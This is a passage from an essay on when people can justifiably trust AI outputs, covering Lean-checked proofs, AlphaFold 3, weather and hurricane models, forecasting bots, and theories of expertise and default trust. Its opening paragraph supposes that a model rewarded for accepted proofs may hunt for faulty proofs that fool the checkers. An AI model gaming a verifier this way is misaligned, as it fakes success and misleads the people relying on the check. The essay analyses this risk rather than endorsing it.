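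Such bugs matter more when a model writes the proofs. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in 1,000, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a million. But a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted may search for faulty proofs that pass both. A checker's good record with mathematicians who were trying to be correct doesn't show how well it will catch those proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false. He also notes that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been retracted. The Riemann hypothesis, the best-known problem about prime numbers, now has an AI proof of about 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read. Lean's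 developers ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

So mathematicians have replaced the specification with a simpler one. Nobody can describe which theorems the model can prove, but a competent person can find out whether the proof is in Lean, whether current versions of several checkers accept it, and whether the statement means what it should. This is a counterexample to the domain requirement only if we count the model alone as the system, since Aaronson then has a warranted belief although nobody knows the model's domain. If we count the checker as part of the system, the domain is the proofs that the checker accepts, and the requirement is met.

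### Catching errors with something weaker than a proof

Few subjects have a checker as strict as Lean, but Rathkopf argues that weaker ones can be enough. He defines hallucinations as outputs that unintentionally misrepresent their subject because of how the model generates them, rather than because of bad data. He thinks that generative models will always produce some, but that scientists can still draw reliable conclusions because only the workflow has to be reliable. The workflow includes everything that filters or qualifies the model's outputs before anyone relies on them.

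His main example is AlphaFold 3. Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape, but the model sometimes draws a compact fold there. Biologists knew that such stretches tend to stay loose and exposed to the surrounding water, so the makers trained the model partly on predictions from an older system that drew them as extended loops. They also had the model generate many candidate structures, which a program ranks, favouring the more exposed ones and penalising those in which atoms overlap heavily. Low confidence scores mark remaining errors for users.

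Rathkopf's other example is the weather model SEEDS, whose forecasts typically consist of 512 versions of the weather. Some may be physically impossible. For instance, a column of warm air has to be taller than a column of cold air to produce the same drop in pressure, and a generated map could break this rule without looking odd. Meteorologists can't test for every such inconsistency, but a single bad version can change the estimated chance of rain by only 1/512, or about 0.2 percentage points. This protection depends on errors being rare and unrelated. If a fifth of the versions contained the same impossible storm, the estimate could be 20 points too high.

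Rathkopf holds that a user can gain knowledge from such a workflow without knowing that it is reliable, but its builders need to know something about the conditions in which the model goes wrong. This relaxes the domain requirement for users, and to some extent for builders. AlphaFold's makers had to know about a kind of mistake and how to recognize it, but they never had to list the proteins it predicts well. Rathkopf adds that where scientists don't understand the subject well enough, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow.

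But a filter designed around known mistakes may miss others. Rathkopf reports that when AlphaFold 3 generated more candidates, the ranking program chose more accurate ones. But in the test on 100 proteins described earlier, the confidence scores didn't reliably pick the best of five. Both results may be right, because a ranking that is good at rejecting poor candidates can still be bad at separating similar ones. Human reviewers can also act as filters, as the doctors who check Nolla's acne prescriptions do, but only for mistakes they can recognise.

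### A record on the cases themselves

Nobody can check a hurricane forecast before the storm arrives. The US National Hurricane Center has nevertheless used AI models since June 2025, and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to Agence France-Presse's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model's forecasts with the Center's official ones for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

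The forecasters don't know which storms the model gets right, but they have a record of how it performs on the task they use it for, and every storm adds to that record within days. The figure in the doctor's brochure came from someone else's patients. Even a record from her own clinic could mislead her if she consulted the classifier only about lesions that puzzled her, since those patients might more often be atypical. The Center avoids this problem as long as it runs the model on every storm.

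Forecasters who rely on the model's record have to assume that coming storms will resemble past ones in whatever affects its accuracy. They have some reason to assume this because the laws of physics will stay the same, but the oceans are warming and DeepMind may change the model. The sample is also small, since an average Atlantic season has 14 named storms and forecasts made on successive days for the same storm are not independent tests. A model that failed badly on 19% of storms would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 14 without a failure (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). One good season can therefore justify confidence in the model's average performance, but not in how it will handle a rare kind of storm. Forecasters can partly guard against such failures by comparing the model with physics-based ones and looking more closely when the forecasts diverge.

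The track record gives a coarse description of where the system is reliable instead of a detailed one, such as "paths of Atlantic storms, up to five days ahead, in conditions like those of recent seasons". Even this coarse description draws some distinctions, since Lowry's comparison separates a storm's path from its strength, and short forecasts from long ones.

The assumption about future cases is harder to defend for forecasts of politics and business. Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems estimate the chances of future events. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first win by an AI system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters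 beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

Someone who wants to use such a bot must assume that her question is like the ones in the contest. That may be reasonable if she asks whether a bill will pass by the autumn, but it is much less so if she asks about a war twenty years from now, because no bot has a track record of twenty-year forecasts. Winning is also partly luck when many entrants have similar skill, so a winner's score tends to overstate how well the bot will do next time. And the bots are improving so quickly that last summer's record may belong to a system nobody uses any more.

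### What do we know about where human experts fail?

Patients don't get a list of the diseases their doctors tend to miss. If they can be warranted in trusting their doctors anyway, it may seem unreasonable to require a similar list before trusting a classifier.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein looked for a general rule about trusting experts. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying the skill of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

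- the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen;
- the professional has had a good chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with feedback.

Experienced nurses in units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Long-term stock pickers fail the first condition because public information predicts share prices too poorly for anyone to learn the skill. Kahneman and Klein also retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of his ability to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. He had plenty of practice and his predictions kept coming true, but the feedback was misleading.

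These conditions are a rough specification. They identify the kinds of task at which a nurse can be expected to be good, though not which babies she will be right about. They also apply to learned models. The paths of hurricanes are fairly regular, and the model's makers had decades of recorded storms to train it on. But meeting both conditions isn't enough. The X-ray model that had learned only to tell patients lying down from patients standing had also found a regular cue, but its feedback was misleading in much the same way as the typhoid doctor's.

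Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are commonly skilled at only some parts of their work and often don't know where their skill ends. Their confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure of an intuition that has no basis. So part of the stricter demand on AI looks like a double standard. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* makes a similar point with an expert bird-watcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher but can't explain exactly how. If her reliability is enough to justify her belief, it is hard to see why a bird-recognition program's reliability shouldn't be. The paper still concludes that people have to limit the domains where they use such models, which are brittle outside the data they learned from.

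One reason to treat AI systems differently from people is that people's mistakes are more familiar. People start with a rough idea of where other people fail, even if nobody has written it down. That idea can be badly wrong for a learned model, as it was for the chatbot that could do hard calculus but not easy calculus.

AI errors can also be more closely correlated than doctors' errors. Suppose an atypical patient sees three doctors, each of whom has a 32% chance of misjudging her lesion. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.32³, or about 3%. If she instead visits three hospitals that use the same classifier, and the photographs are similar, that probability is nearly 32%, so a second opinion from the same model adds almost no information. Doctors' errors aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks, and a generation of surgeons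 made the same mistake about radical mastectomy. The difference is one of degree, and it will be larger where a few models serve most hospitals.

A more practical reason to ask for better evidence about a classifier than about a doctor is that it is easier to get. A hospital can run the classifier on 10,000 old photographs with known diagnoses in an afternoon, and the results hold for every copy. No doctor would sit through 10,000 test cases, and her results would tell us little about her colleagues. Asking for more evidence about the classifier isn't a double standard, because it only expects people to use information they can easily get.

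### Trust until there is a reason for doubt

Some philosophers think trust doesn't require prior evidence of reliability. Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a person is entitled to accept a claim that she understands and that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. A visitor who asks a stranger for the time, for example, may believe the answer without first checking whether the stranger is reliable. Burge reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to say true things.

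A chatbot's answers are intelligible, but *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI breaks the link between looking convincing and being true. In a study it cites, reviewers took 32% of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine scientific ones. The paper also discusses systems that reconstruct what a person is seeing from her brain activity, where the model can produce a photorealistic picture even if the brain signal contributed almost nothing. The claim that the link is broken is too strong, since most fluent answers from current models are true. But if a model's false answers look as good as its true ones, an answer's appearance is no evidence of whether it is true. The user then has only the model's general success rate on questions like hers, which is the kind of evidence Burge thought she didn't need.

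Crispin Wright's version of default trust is narrower. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), he allows someone to take a presupposition for granted if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The skin classifier fails the second condition, as Roxanne's petrol gauge did. A hospital can test the classifier against biopsies, and the assumption that microscopes and pathologists are reliable is more secure than the assumption that the classifier is.

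Burge's entitlement lasts only until a defeater appears. It is common knowledge that AI systems do much worse on some cases than on others, but this need not be a defeater. Suppose a colleague tells the doctor that the classifier is bad with certain patients, but can't say which. This shouldn't lower her confidence about a patient from the tested population, because the brochure's 95% already includes the bad cases. It does give her a reason to find out which patients these are, and to doubt that the figure will hold at a clinic with a different mix of patients.

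Knowing that a system's reliability is uneven undermines the justification for trusting it beyond the cases it has been tested on, but not within them. This affects chatbots more than classifiers, because most chatbot users have no tested cases to rely on. Eyesight is uneven too, but people can usually tell when something like fog makes it unreliable. Other animals can't always tell. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* mentions that dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies mistake pools of oil for water, land in them and get stuck.

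Restoring trust after such a warning may take less than a full specification. In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) think that a person relies on a device responsibly if she can notice when it stops working. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user. An early version often fails to mention closed doors. Amna, a user, learns to believe the device when it speaks and to infer nothing from its silence, and eventually does so without thinking. Like John, the necktie seller who carries his ties to the door, she has a habit that keeps her within the range where her source is reliable, though unlike him she can also state her rule.

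Naeem and Hauser admit that such rules are hard to find when a device fails rarely or at random. If EarSpeak missed one table in a hundred, or called tables desks, Amna might see no pattern. She learned about the doors because she kept walking into them. Someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms and gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out it was wrong, so they can use the chatbot for years without learning when to ignore it.
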